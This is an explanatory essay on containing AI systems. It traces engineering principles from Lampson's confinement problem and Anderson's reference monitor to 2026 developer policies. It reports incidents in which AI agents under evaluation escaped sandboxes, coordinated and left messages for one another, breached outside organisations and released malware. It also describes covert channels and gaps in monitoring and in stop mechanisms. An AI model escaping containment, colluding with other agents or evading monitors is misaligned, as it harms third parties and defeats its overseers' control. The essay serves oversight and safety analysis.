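# Containing AI: from general principles to verified engineering

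## What containment means and what separates a principle from a plan

In AI research, containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or change outside a defined boundary, whatever the system tries to do. Developers need it mostly for testing what a new model can do, because they have to let the model write and run programs, use tools and work for long stretches on hard problems before they know how it will behave. They usually use a sandbox, a computing environment that limits a program's access to anything outside it. Computer scientists faced the same problem in the 1960s, when many people began to share one machine and some of the programs on it came from strangers.

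According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now confines its frontier models (the most capable models of the day) during research with sandboxes, with virtual machines that separate the work from the physical computer, and with network barriers that cut a whole cluster of machines off from the internet. OpenAI adds that a July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. A list like this names the barriers but doesn't specify how much may get past them or how an outsider would find out.

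### One rule and its gaps

A containment principle is a general statement of what containment should achieve, with no test that would show whether a developer had achieved it. One example is the rule that a model under evaluation must not affect any system outside its test environment. Hardly anyone would object to this rule, but two laboratories could both endorse it, build quite different safeguards and both claim to have followed it.

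The first step is to decide which systems the rule covers. The server that records the model's actions is outside the sandbox, but the evaluation cannot run without it. A store of software packages may serve both the evaluation and a dozen other teams. Until someone marks the boundary on a diagram, people can define "outside" however suits them.

It is also unclear which effects count. Deleting a file on a stranger's computer plainly does, and sending a single request to a web page probably does too. But a model that uses its processor heavily also slows other jobs on the same machine and draws more power. A rule against every effect would forbid the evaluation, since the model's answers are meant to affect the researchers who read them.

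The rule also doesn't give an acceptable probability of escape. Read literally, "must not" means never, and no one can show that an escape will never happen when equipment breaks and people misconfigure software. An engineer needs a figure and needs to know whether it applies to one run or a year of runs. If the chance of escape is one in a million per run, a laboratory that performs 100,000 independent runs a year has roughly a 10% chance of at least one escape that year.

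The remaining question is what evidence shows that the containment works, and who checks that evidence. A month of failed break-in attempts differs from a mathematical proof, and both differ from an assurance by the team whose schedule depends on the evaluation going ahead.

Engineers use a few terms to close such gaps. The examples in the table all concern an imaginary evaluation, and their figures are illustrative.

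| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Limiting what an AI system can reach or change outside a defined boundary, whatever it tries to do | A model that writes hostile code in its sandbox still cannot alter a file on any other machine. |
| Boundary | The line between what the contained system may affect and everything else | The model may change anything on one virtual machine and nothing on the computer that hosts it. |
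| Threat model | A statement of what designers assume the contained system can do and which failures they must prevent | The model finds software flaws as well as a skilled human attacker, has two weeks, and must not reach the internet. |
| Requirement | A statement of what the barrier must do, precise enough for a checker to find it met or unmet | No network traffic from the virtual machine leaves the evaluation network. |
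| Acceptance criterion | The measured result that counts as meeting a requirement | A recorder on the outgoing cable picks up no such traffic during 30 days of attack by an outside team. |
| Specification | The full set of requirements against which engineers build and check a design | The traffic rule stands beside rules for log files, shared storage, resets and staff access. |
| Verification | Showing that the thing built meets its specification | An engineer compares the installed firewall settings with the specified ones and finds no difference. |
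| Validation | Showing that the specification captures what people wanted | A reviewer asks how results leave the building and learns that the specification omits USB drives. |
| Trusted base | The parts and assumptions that must be right for a proof or safety claim to hold and that the proof does not check | A proof about the firewall program takes for granted that the processor executes instructions correctly. |

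Verification and validation can fail independently. The engineers in the table could verify every line of their firewall, and containment could still fail because of the USB drive. More work on the firewall would not reveal the mistake, because the firewall already meets its specification.

Every safety claim has a trusted base, though few developers write theirs down. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) lists its own item by item. The paper gives a machine-checked proof that a layer of software between a model and the outside world obeys a fixed policy, whatever action the model requests through it. The proof assumes nothing about the model's training or motives, but it does assume that the policy is right, that the proof-checking software works, that the definitions connecting the mathematics to the running program are accurate, and that every external effect passes through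 the layer. The operating system and hardware are outside the proof, so people have to audit them by ordinary means.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote. Even if the computer restricts the program to the data it needs, the program can still pass that data to the program's owner. The customer will usually see no sign of the leak, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves wrong answers as evidence. Lampson called preventing such leaks the "confinement problem."

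His list of possible leaks begins with the obvious ones, in which the program writes to a file that its owner can read or sends its owner a message. Less obviously, if the owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, the program can encode a few bits in the amount. If the system refuses to let one program write to a file while another reads it, the program can signal by opening and closing files while a second program keeps testing whether they are free. The program can also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, which changes the speed of the whole machine, and another program running on it can measure those changes.

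Total isolation, the rule that a confined program may call no other program, blocks all of this. Lampson called the rule "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the supervisor (the part of the operating system that manages the machine) can carry a signal. He relaxed it to let a confined program call another program that is also confined or that the customer trusts. The supervisor has to be one of the trusted programs, and to deserve that trust it must block every channel. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and his own list held only the ones he had been able to think of.

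He sorted the channels into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody designed for communication. Fairly ordinary techniques can deal with storage once someone has found all of it. For the other two, he proposed that the customer determine in advance what goes into each channel and that the supervisor enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating dummy disk activity. Because enforcement could be very inefficient, he also mentioned a less demanding option for customers willing to accept some leakage, which is to limit the capacity of the covert channels.

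Lampson gave that idea only one sentence, but it changes the kind of claim a designer has to defend. Noise does not close a channel. As he pointed out, information theory supplies codes that can get a message through reliably, though slowly, as long as the program has any effect on the machine. "No leakage" is therefore close to unattainable on a shared machine, but an engineer can design for and measure "no more than so many bits per second." Someone must still choose that limit based on the secret being protected. One bit per second adds up to 86,400 bits a day, or about 11 kilobytes, which would hardly matter to a studio protecting a film but is more than enough to give away a bank's password.

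Lampson worried only about information getting out. A model under evaluation might also change something outside, and an earlier work addresses that threat better.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share one computer. It asked a panel of specialists what this would take. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's view that no commercial system could safely allow it. Designers had built protections against accidents, but the panel's threat model was a malicious user with a legitimate account, who may write any program and uses one to seize control of the operating system.

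Anderson attributed much of the weakness to the lack of a model, meaning an exact statement of what a secure system would be. Without one, developers could not translate security requirements into technical specifications or derive acceptance criteria for the finished product. So they added protective measures wherever it seemed sensible, and nobody could certify the result or tell whether the measures covered every place that needed them.

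The panel based its remedy on an idea called the reference monitor. It can be pictured as a mechanism that checks a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, device or other program. Each cell lists the permitted operations, such as reading or writing. Whenever a program tries to access one of these, the mechanism looks up the cell and allows or refuses the attempt. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, described this mechanism as a device for the containment of running programs.

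The mechanism had to meet three conditions. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is useless. The system must always invoke it; any program that runs without the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same conditions. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise, Anderson argued, no one can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system. In the second volume he equated "small enough" with being capable of proof.

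To be effective, a guard has to resist tampering and be in constant use, but it doesn't have to meet the last condition, small size, because an enormous mechanism might happen to be flawless. Anderson ruled out such a mechanism because nobody could confirm that it was flawless. Designers therefore had to plan for checking before anyone wrote the code.

Anderson applied the conditions to a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while it was carrying out a user's request. This breaks the condition that the system must always invoke the mechanism. If the operating system itself is counted as the mechanism, then the mechanism is far too big to check, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. As evidence that the system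 could be tampered with, Anderson cited only the number of successful break-ins.

As he acknowledged, the reference monitor depends on the system knowing who each user is, on other measures protecting the building and the cables, and on the hardware working. Lampson's note exposes a further gap. A reference monitor checks references, and a program that signals by slowing the machine down makes no forbidden reference, so a mechanism could satisfy all three conditions and still let the signal through.

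### The AI containment papers of 2016 and 2017

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) extended these concerns to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. They saw the usual practice as circular, because developers test a system to learn whether it is dangerous, but the testing may not be safe if it is. They defined containment as both keeping the system from tampering with its surroundings without authorization and preserving the integrity of what researchers observe during the test.

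They wanted six features in a container. It should block unintended channels in and out, including radio interference and the remains of deleted files on a disk. It should keep the system from doctoring logs and debugging information. It should support tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut the system down if something looks wrong. The system should be unable to remove these checks or study them in detail. Researchers should be able to repeat a run on the same inputs and get the same result. After each test, they should be able to restore the hardware to a clean state. Finally, experiments running side by side should be unable to communicate with each other.

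Most of these features have little to do with the internet, so the authors were unimpressed by the air gap, the physical disconnection of a computer from outside networks. An air gap removes some channels, but it doesn't protect the logs or stop a system from leaving altered code in the hardware that carries over to the next test. In 2016 they knew of no available software that met all their requirements.

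They also divided containment mechanisms into light, medium and heavy. Light containment takes a developer about as much effort as adopting a software library. Medium containment noticeably reduces performance or convenience, and heavy containment severely hinders the work. A year later, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) listed firewalls, virtual machines and ordinary sandboxes as examples of light containment, and specialized hardware or live outside supervision as examples of medium containment. Heavy measures included restricting the system to a handful of yes-or-no answers.

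The categories supported the fair argument that researchers in a race will not adopt measures that cripple their work, so less disruptive measures deserve study. But they rank containment by how much it hinders research. A developer who reports medium containment has told an inspector how much inconvenience the laboratory accepted, and almost nothing about the chance of an escape. Heavy containment comes closer to a security standard, because the 2017 guidelines reserve the term for systems that people have strong theoretical reason to think cannot be circumvented. However, the guidelines do not specify what result would show that a system meets this standard.

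In other respects the guidelines did move towards engineering. They included a preliminary threat model based on a list of abilities, such as hacking and social manipulation, and on the assumption that an advanced system will seek to preserve itself and gather resources. They also named soundness, breadth of coverage, and usability as criteria of success. A design counts as sound if people would eventually become confident in it after enough independent review. This is a sensible aim for a research programme, but it fails as an acceptance criterion because it sets no point at which reviewers can stop.

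Babcock and colleagues acknowledged that they were leaving much of the work to others. Someone would have to estimate upper and lower bounds on a system's skill at finding software flaws, then match levels of containment to levels of ability. Sandboxes would have to be adapted to clusters of computers with graphics processors, whose drivers need deep access to the hardware. Developers would also have to set the policy on whom the system may communicate with, and how. Existing tools were also a concern, because every major virtualization and sandboxing product the team examined had had a critical flaw come to light within the previous two years.

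*A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment* (Pittman and Soboleski, 2018) complained that writers on containment used inconsistent definitions and that the wider field lacked a measurable or repeatable standard. It offered an ontology, a structured vocabulary with 32 entries. Agreed terms are useful, but a container can't be tested against a vocabulary.

A more recent definition gives an inspector specific things to check. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes a sandbox by eight components: the system under test, its environment, the boundary, the inputs that experimenters control, the monitors, the means of intervention, the records, and the residual risk. For the residual risk, a developer must write down what may still cross the boundary despite the controls. In the paper's example of a warehouse robot on a test stand, this includes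 contact with people, whom the stand does not represent, and untested combinations of delays.

### From the rule to something an inspector can check

Anderson's panel had already planned to decide which threats the system must withstand, then write a model of a system that withstands them, refine the model into a design, and build and certify the system. Once a threat model exists, the work of containing AI has six steps: requirement, design, proof, testing, argument and inspection.

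A requirement defines what the barrier must do and what result would count as success. It specifies which systems are covered, which effects are prohibited, and how probable those effects may be. For example, "The chance that a run changes any machine outside this list must be below one in a million" is a requirement, even if it is hard to meet. If developers don't set a requirement, no later test can fail, because they haven't defined failure.

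The design specifies how the barriers will meet the requirement and what happens when one of them breaks. Without a design, developers end up patching a system built for another purpose, and Anderson saw little chance of making it secure afterwards. Babcock and colleagues envisaged several layers of dissimilar mechanisms, so that an attacker who exploited a flaw in one would still face the next.

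Only formal proof can show that a design meets its specification in every case, including those nobody thought to test, and it covers only the parts of the design that the mathematics describes. Without a proof, a developer can be confident only about the cases someone has tested.

Testing shows whether the real installation, with its actual cables, settings and staff, behaves as designed. A proof about software won't reveal that a technician used the wrong socket. But testing cannot replace the steps before it, as Anderson argued about "tiger teams", groups of experts who tried to break into systems to expose their weaknesses. A successful break-in reveals a flaw, but repairing that flaw gives no assurance about the rest of the system. None of the teams he knew of had failed, but he held that if one did, the system's security would simply be unknown, since so much depends on who was on the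 team. This slightly overstates the case, because failure by a capable team with generous time and access is some evidence of security, though it is hard to say how much.

By this stage a developer may hold a proof about one component, test results for a second and a maintenance record for a third. Engineers set out the argument that this evidence together justifies running this model in this setting in a document called a safety case. Without one, gaps between the pieces of evidence go unnoticed. For example, the proof may rely on an operating system that no one examined. Singh and colleagues propose that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. Under that rule, a second proof about the firewall does not strengthen the claim while the USB drives remain unexamined.

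Inspection tests whether a competent person with no stake in the result would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Babcock and colleagues cite a security maxim that anyone can invent a system which he himself cannot break. Developers who recheck their own work will tend to miss what they missed the first time. An outside inspector needs the requirement, the design and the evidence in order to compare them with the equipment. An inspector who had only the rule that a model must not affect any system outside its test environment would have to invent the requirement before checking anything, and another inspector might well invent a different one.

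## What AI developers have published, and where containment failed in 2026

The barriers listed at the start of the previous section come from OpenAI's account of November 18, 2026. The account is a good source of requirements because OpenAI wrote it after two containment failures of its own. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and most of the barriers belong to the research stage.

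Once OpenAI puts a model to work internally, employees can let it use the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's account. The company then relies more on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend), protections built into its systems and live monitoring. Giving the model this access is sensible, because it needs to read the company's code to help write it. But the rule that a model must not affect any system outside its test environment applies only while there is a test environment. After that, OpenAI depends less on barriers and has to defend a claim about how the model behaves.

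### Principles, requirements and two numbers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), the oldest of its relevant documents, governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities. If a model under development reaches the Critical level, OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight, but none of them has a stated level of risk to judge against. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the European Union's AI Act, may define catastrophic risk differently, so an inspector would first have to ask which definition applies.

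OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, set out more specific rules. In October the company cut off its frontier models' internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). In November it announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system, and Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) covers it in more detail. The table sorts the main statements by the definitions in the previous section.

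| Statement | Source | Kind | What an inspector would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards sufficiently minimize risk while a Critical model is in development | OpenAI, April 2025 | Principle | A level of risk |
| Standards for monitoring, alignment and security stay ahead of the risks | OpenAI, August 2026 | Principle | A way to measure "ahead" |
| Frontier models have no internet access during training | Campbell, October 2026 | Requirement | A method of measurement and a period |
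| One compromised job or supporting service does not by itself open the internet or other internal networks | OpenAI, August 2026 | Requirement | A list of services and a rule for testing each |
| Monitors cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, August 2026 | Requirement | The share of violations a monitor must catch |
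| Every research job in which a model acts as an agent has an approved safety case | Raj, November 2026 | Requirement | The standard for approval |
| Staff pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false | OpenAI, August 2026 | Requirement with acceptance criterion | Records of real alerts |
| Model output halts within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it | OpenAI, November 2026 | Requirement with acceptance criterion | Independent measurements |

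(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for good results.)

Only the last two rows contain numbers, and both measure how fast OpenAI reacts after trouble is detected, not how well it contains a model. A laboratory could meet both targets even if a model escaped every week, as long as it stopped each escape on time. None of the eight statements gives a tolerated amount of leakage or a probability of escape.

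OpenAI's rule about a single compromise comes closest to an engineering requirement for the boundary. An inspector could assume that an attacker controls each supporting service in turn, and look for a way out. OpenAI doesn't specify how hard the inspector should look, or what should happen if two services fail together.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something concerning. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and Control Room takes up to 35 seconds to stop the model. If every step takes the full time allowed, the model stops about an hour after detection, and Control Room accounts for about 1% of that time. By November OpenAI had shortened this process in one case. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an automatic stop whenever monitoring detects that a model has reached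 the internet.

The stopping mechanism is decently designed. Raj explains that each research job has an identification number, and whenever the job wants output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, Control Room denies permission. The 35-second delay occurs because the system stores recent permissions for a while instead of checking each time. If Control Room breaks down, all requests are refused. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because research code is scattered across many teams and changes constantly, which makes it a poor place for a critical protection.

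Like Anderson's reference monitor, Control Room stands in the path of every request, but it controls only access to the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running after Control Room has cut it off from the model. A script that the model had already started could presumably keep running too. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not disclosed independent results for the 35-second figure, how often it has used the system, or the rate of false alarms.

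### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Frontier developers' published policies tend to cover when to act more than what a barrier must do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists features the policies share, including timetables for evaluations, an intention to test for a model's full abilities, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updates. The feature closest to containment is a commitment to halt development if a capability of concern emerges before the appropriate safeguards are in place.

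Such a commitment matters because it settles what a developer does when no adequate barrier exists, but someone still has to say what "appropriate" means. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier promises to pause, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, whose findings were reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic had changed its policy in February and would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

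The Future of Life Institute's regular report card, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), ranked Anthropic first with a C+ and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The grades compare companies across six broad domains and can't be used to estimate how often a sandbox fails to contain a model. The institute placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader suite of evaluations than its rivals. But when Axios reported the grades on July 7, models in OpenAI's research environments had already been getting onto the internet for weeks.

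### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a separate investigation on the same day.

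OpenAI claimed that its controls isolated the models from the internet, and it had tested and validated the sandbox. During the earlier training of the model mainly responsible, the company had also left communication between agents (copies of a model, each working through its own task) switched off in many environments.

The first assumption to fail was that an internal store of software packages, which the sandboxes could reach, would do nothing except deliver packages. The isolation of the whole arrangement depended on this. This looks more like a failure of validation than of verification, with the package store playing the same role as the USB drive in the previous section.

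OpenAI's threat model also seems to have underestimated how the models would behave together and how long they would persist. Agents with separate tasks found ways to pool their work, and they rarely gave up. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some tasks may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Planning for one skilled attacker with an afternoon to spend does not cover hundreds of agents that share notes and cannot finish their work honestly.

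OpenAI also assumed that an internal evaluation needed fewer safeguards than a public product. It had invested heavily in chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads the reasoning a model writes as it works, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and supporting software of the public ChatGPT product.

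Both results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own review of a known failure. The company acknowledges that during the investigation it used hindsight to make its monitor better at recognizing this kind of behaviour. The head start of more than a day is therefore weak evidence of how well monitoring would work on a failure nobody has seen yet.

According to OpenAI's timeline, the first unintended internet access occurred on May 26, 54 days before the alert that exposed the whole affair on July 19. An internal team had already seen disallowed internet access, and agents leaving messages for one another, in late May. On July 5, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, made repairs and later rebuilt the affected service. Evaluations then resumed. The leaders responsible for that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. By July 8, agents had regained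 access to the internet. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected that intrusion to its own alert on July 20.

People had detected the failure early but had not passed the information on. A stronger sandbox would not fix that. OpenAI changed its procedures as well as its barriers, adding clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

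OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It then reviewed research jobs one by one against stricter isolation rules, and a significant number were still waiting on August 18. OpenAI estimates that the expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

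The company also now trains its models with rewards for recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This may well reduce how often models try to cross the boundary, but it does not strengthen the boundary.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI disclosed its part in the affair on July 21. According to Campus Technology, Anthropic then reviewed its records and, on July 30, reported three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity evaluations and gained unauthorized access. The incidents called into question the usual containment claim for such tests, that a model attacks only the targets built for it.

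This time the failed assumption was that the evaluations had been configured as planned. The Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, traced the misconfigured evaluations back to April and named Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The breached organizations were real. In one case, malicious software that Mythos 5 had made public ran on 15 systems.

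In engineering terms, this was a failure of verification, because the installation did not match its specification. Anthropic's plan may have been sound, and checking can catch this kind of failure. The oldest incident had gone unrecognized for at least three months, but a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure found all three incidents within nine days of that disclosure. The evidence had apparently been available before anyone looked for it.

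In August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By November, it had tightened its rules for evaluations and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

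Anthropic also delayed a stage of pre-training, the early phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Exame reports that it did so to strengthen safety. The delay lasted six weeks and the decision was independent of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the technology site TechCrunch. The two accounts are compatible, but the second means that the delay does not count as one of the repairs. The remaining repairs mostly consist of stopping risky activities. A suspension works only while it lasts, and it does not settle how the company will check the configuration when the tests resume.

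### OpenAI's training-run incident of September 20

By late August OpenAI had announced network controls meant to keep higher-risk work off the internet even if one component failed. But on September 20 a research model in training obtained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, attributes the access to a configuration error. OpenAI, like Anthropic, had therefore wrongly assumed that the installed settings matched the intended ones.

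That is discouraging, because OpenAI was not complacent in September. It had defined new requirements, attacked its own environments to test them and spent weeks moving work into safer ones. The requirement that no single failure should open access to the internet was sound but limited, and a mistake in the settings defeated it.

Detection went better than in July. According to the company, a monitor (a second model that watches the one in training) detected the contact. The Insider's account doesn't say how long after the contact the alert came, which is what an inspector would most want to know. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家 reported, and resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

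A filtered connection is safe only while every rule in the filter is right, and staff edit such rules all the time. With no connection, fewer settings can go wrong, and an inspector can check the isolation more easily. But models in training use outside material such as software packages, so OpenAI must now supply whatever they need from within. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, calls the result an "offline world". The company also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries.

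Control Room followed on November 9. It would not have prevented the September contact, but a monitor can now order a stop directly. OpenAI also accepted a commercial cost. According to Exame, it postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, although it released two successors on November 17.

### The proposal for shared thresholds

On November 30 OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes the proposal's two principles. Developers would agree on limits that can change as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and they would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold of capability.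 OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor a model, because it finds that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other evaluations, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece of text that came next, its loss on that piece is −log *p*. The average loss over a long text is the log-perplexity.

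OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a safety metric in an essay of November 22. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports his figures. On OpenAI's main dataset, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model began to resolve open mathematics problems at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these figures are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely continuations, compared with about 2.1 for the later model.

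Pachocki himself lists serious weaknesses in perplexity as a measure for rule-makers, though they have reason to like a single number that falls as models improve. Developers use different training data and test sets, and perplexity doesn't map directly onto particular tasks. The most serious weakness for rule-making is that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a model could become much more dangerous while its score did not change. InfoCom also notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from text in its internal codebase.

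If developers solved all this and agreed on a scale, they would know when a safeguard is due, but not what it must achieve. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis from the site ai-today.org, makes this distinction well. OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first cutoff or the evidence that would pass the monitoring check. It would also need someone to review the evidence and someone with the power to require a pause. According to InfoCom, OpenAI also leaves enforcement and the role of governments open.

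Pachocki's essay is slightly more concrete. He proposes that developers stay below a common limit until monitoring reaches a milestone, such as the development of a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. But a successor might be worse than the monitors it replaces, so developing one would show little. An acceptance criterion would specify what share of violations the new monitor must catch and under what test conditions. The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed to Pachocki's plan.

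### Why the public plans are thin

The missing detail may not exist, and some of it did not exist when it was needed. OpenAI defined its stronger security requirements and clarified who could stop a run only in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Its account of the incident includes a day-by-day timeline and extracts from the agents' reasoning, but not what the sandbox had to withstand when the company "tested and validated" it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave guidelines for safety cases and called such documents an "aspirational north star", which suggests that the company did not yet have any.

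It is also possible that developers have the detail but withhold it, and they have some good reasons to. One is security. In July, some agents had read the published paper and code for the evaluation they were taking, so a developer can no longer assume that a contained system hasn't read what was published about its containment. Another is competition. Pachocki published perplexity figures while conceding that they give rivals a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

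Companies facing lawsuits also have little incentive to publish a numerical standard that a court could later find they had missed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 showing a "loss of control".

Security and competition are much better reasons to withhold designs than to withhold acceptance criteria. A firewall's settings would help an attacker, but a requirement that outside testers fail to get any traffic out for 30 days would help very little, and a rival would learn nothing from it about how to build a better model. OpenAI published the 35-second limit and explained what causes the delay. If it had a comparable figure for the boundary, it would have little security or competitive reason to hide it, which makes it more likely that the figure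 doesn't exist.

The legal reason is harder to dismiss because it applies most to criteria. Outsiders may learn more from the evaluators whom OpenAI agreed to admit in November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions, which would at least let readers tell whether a standard is confidential or doesn't exist.

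## Turning a principle into a measurable requirement

OpenAI's published rules limit how long a model may keep running after a stop order, but set no limit on how much may leave the sandbox. To set that limit, a developer has to name the harm, draw the boundary, state the threat model, choose something to measure and set the acceptance criterion. The order matters because each decision depends on the earlier ones, so a precise criterion can't make up for a vaguely defined harm.

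A model under evaluation must not affect any system outside its test environment. This rule covers several harms. The model might break into a stranger's computer. It might copy out its own weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough hardware can use to run the model. It might pass a password to somebody who uses it weeks later. A barrier that prevents one of these harms may not prevent the others.

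The harm to be prevented determines where the boundary goes. A boundary meant to prevent theft of the weights has to enclose the servers that hold them. One meant to prevent break-ins should run much closer to the model, because the July attack on Hugging Face depended on an internal package store doing more than OpenAI had assumed.

The threat model then specifies how skilled the AI model is, how long it has, how many copies can work together and what they can tamper with. Singh and colleagues count corruption of the test apparatus as a threat, along with harm to the outside world. A log that shows no violations is worthless as evidence if the model can edit it.

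The measured quantity should rise and fall with the harm, and two people who measure it should get the same result. Bytes sent over the outgoing cable are a better measure than a count of alerts, which drops to zero when the monitor breaks. The acceptance criterion should include a number, a time period and the test conditions.

### Recombinant DNA: rules for an unknown hazard

Biologists made these decisions in the 1970s about a danger that nobody had observed. Recombinant DNA is a technique, first reported in 1972, for joining DNA from different species. Researchers usually put the joined DNA into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which copies the foreign DNA each time it divides. Biologists worried that a bacterium with a foreign gene might escape, cause disease and spread.

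Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, recounts how scientists themselves raised the alarm. In 1974 a committee chaired by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. About 150 people met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California and recommended that most of the work go ahead with suitable containment.

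Asilomar's main new idea was biological containment, the use of organisms that can barely survive outside a laboratory. Walls and filters fail when someone props a door open or carries bacteria home on a sleeve, but weakened bacteria carried out this way would die.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines, reprinted in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), define four levels of physical containment. P1 is an ordinary microbiology laboratory with open benches. P2 restricts access during experiments and adds safety cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air. At P3, air flows inward through the whole laboratory. At P4, scientists work through glove ports in airtight cabinets, inside an isolated building or area.

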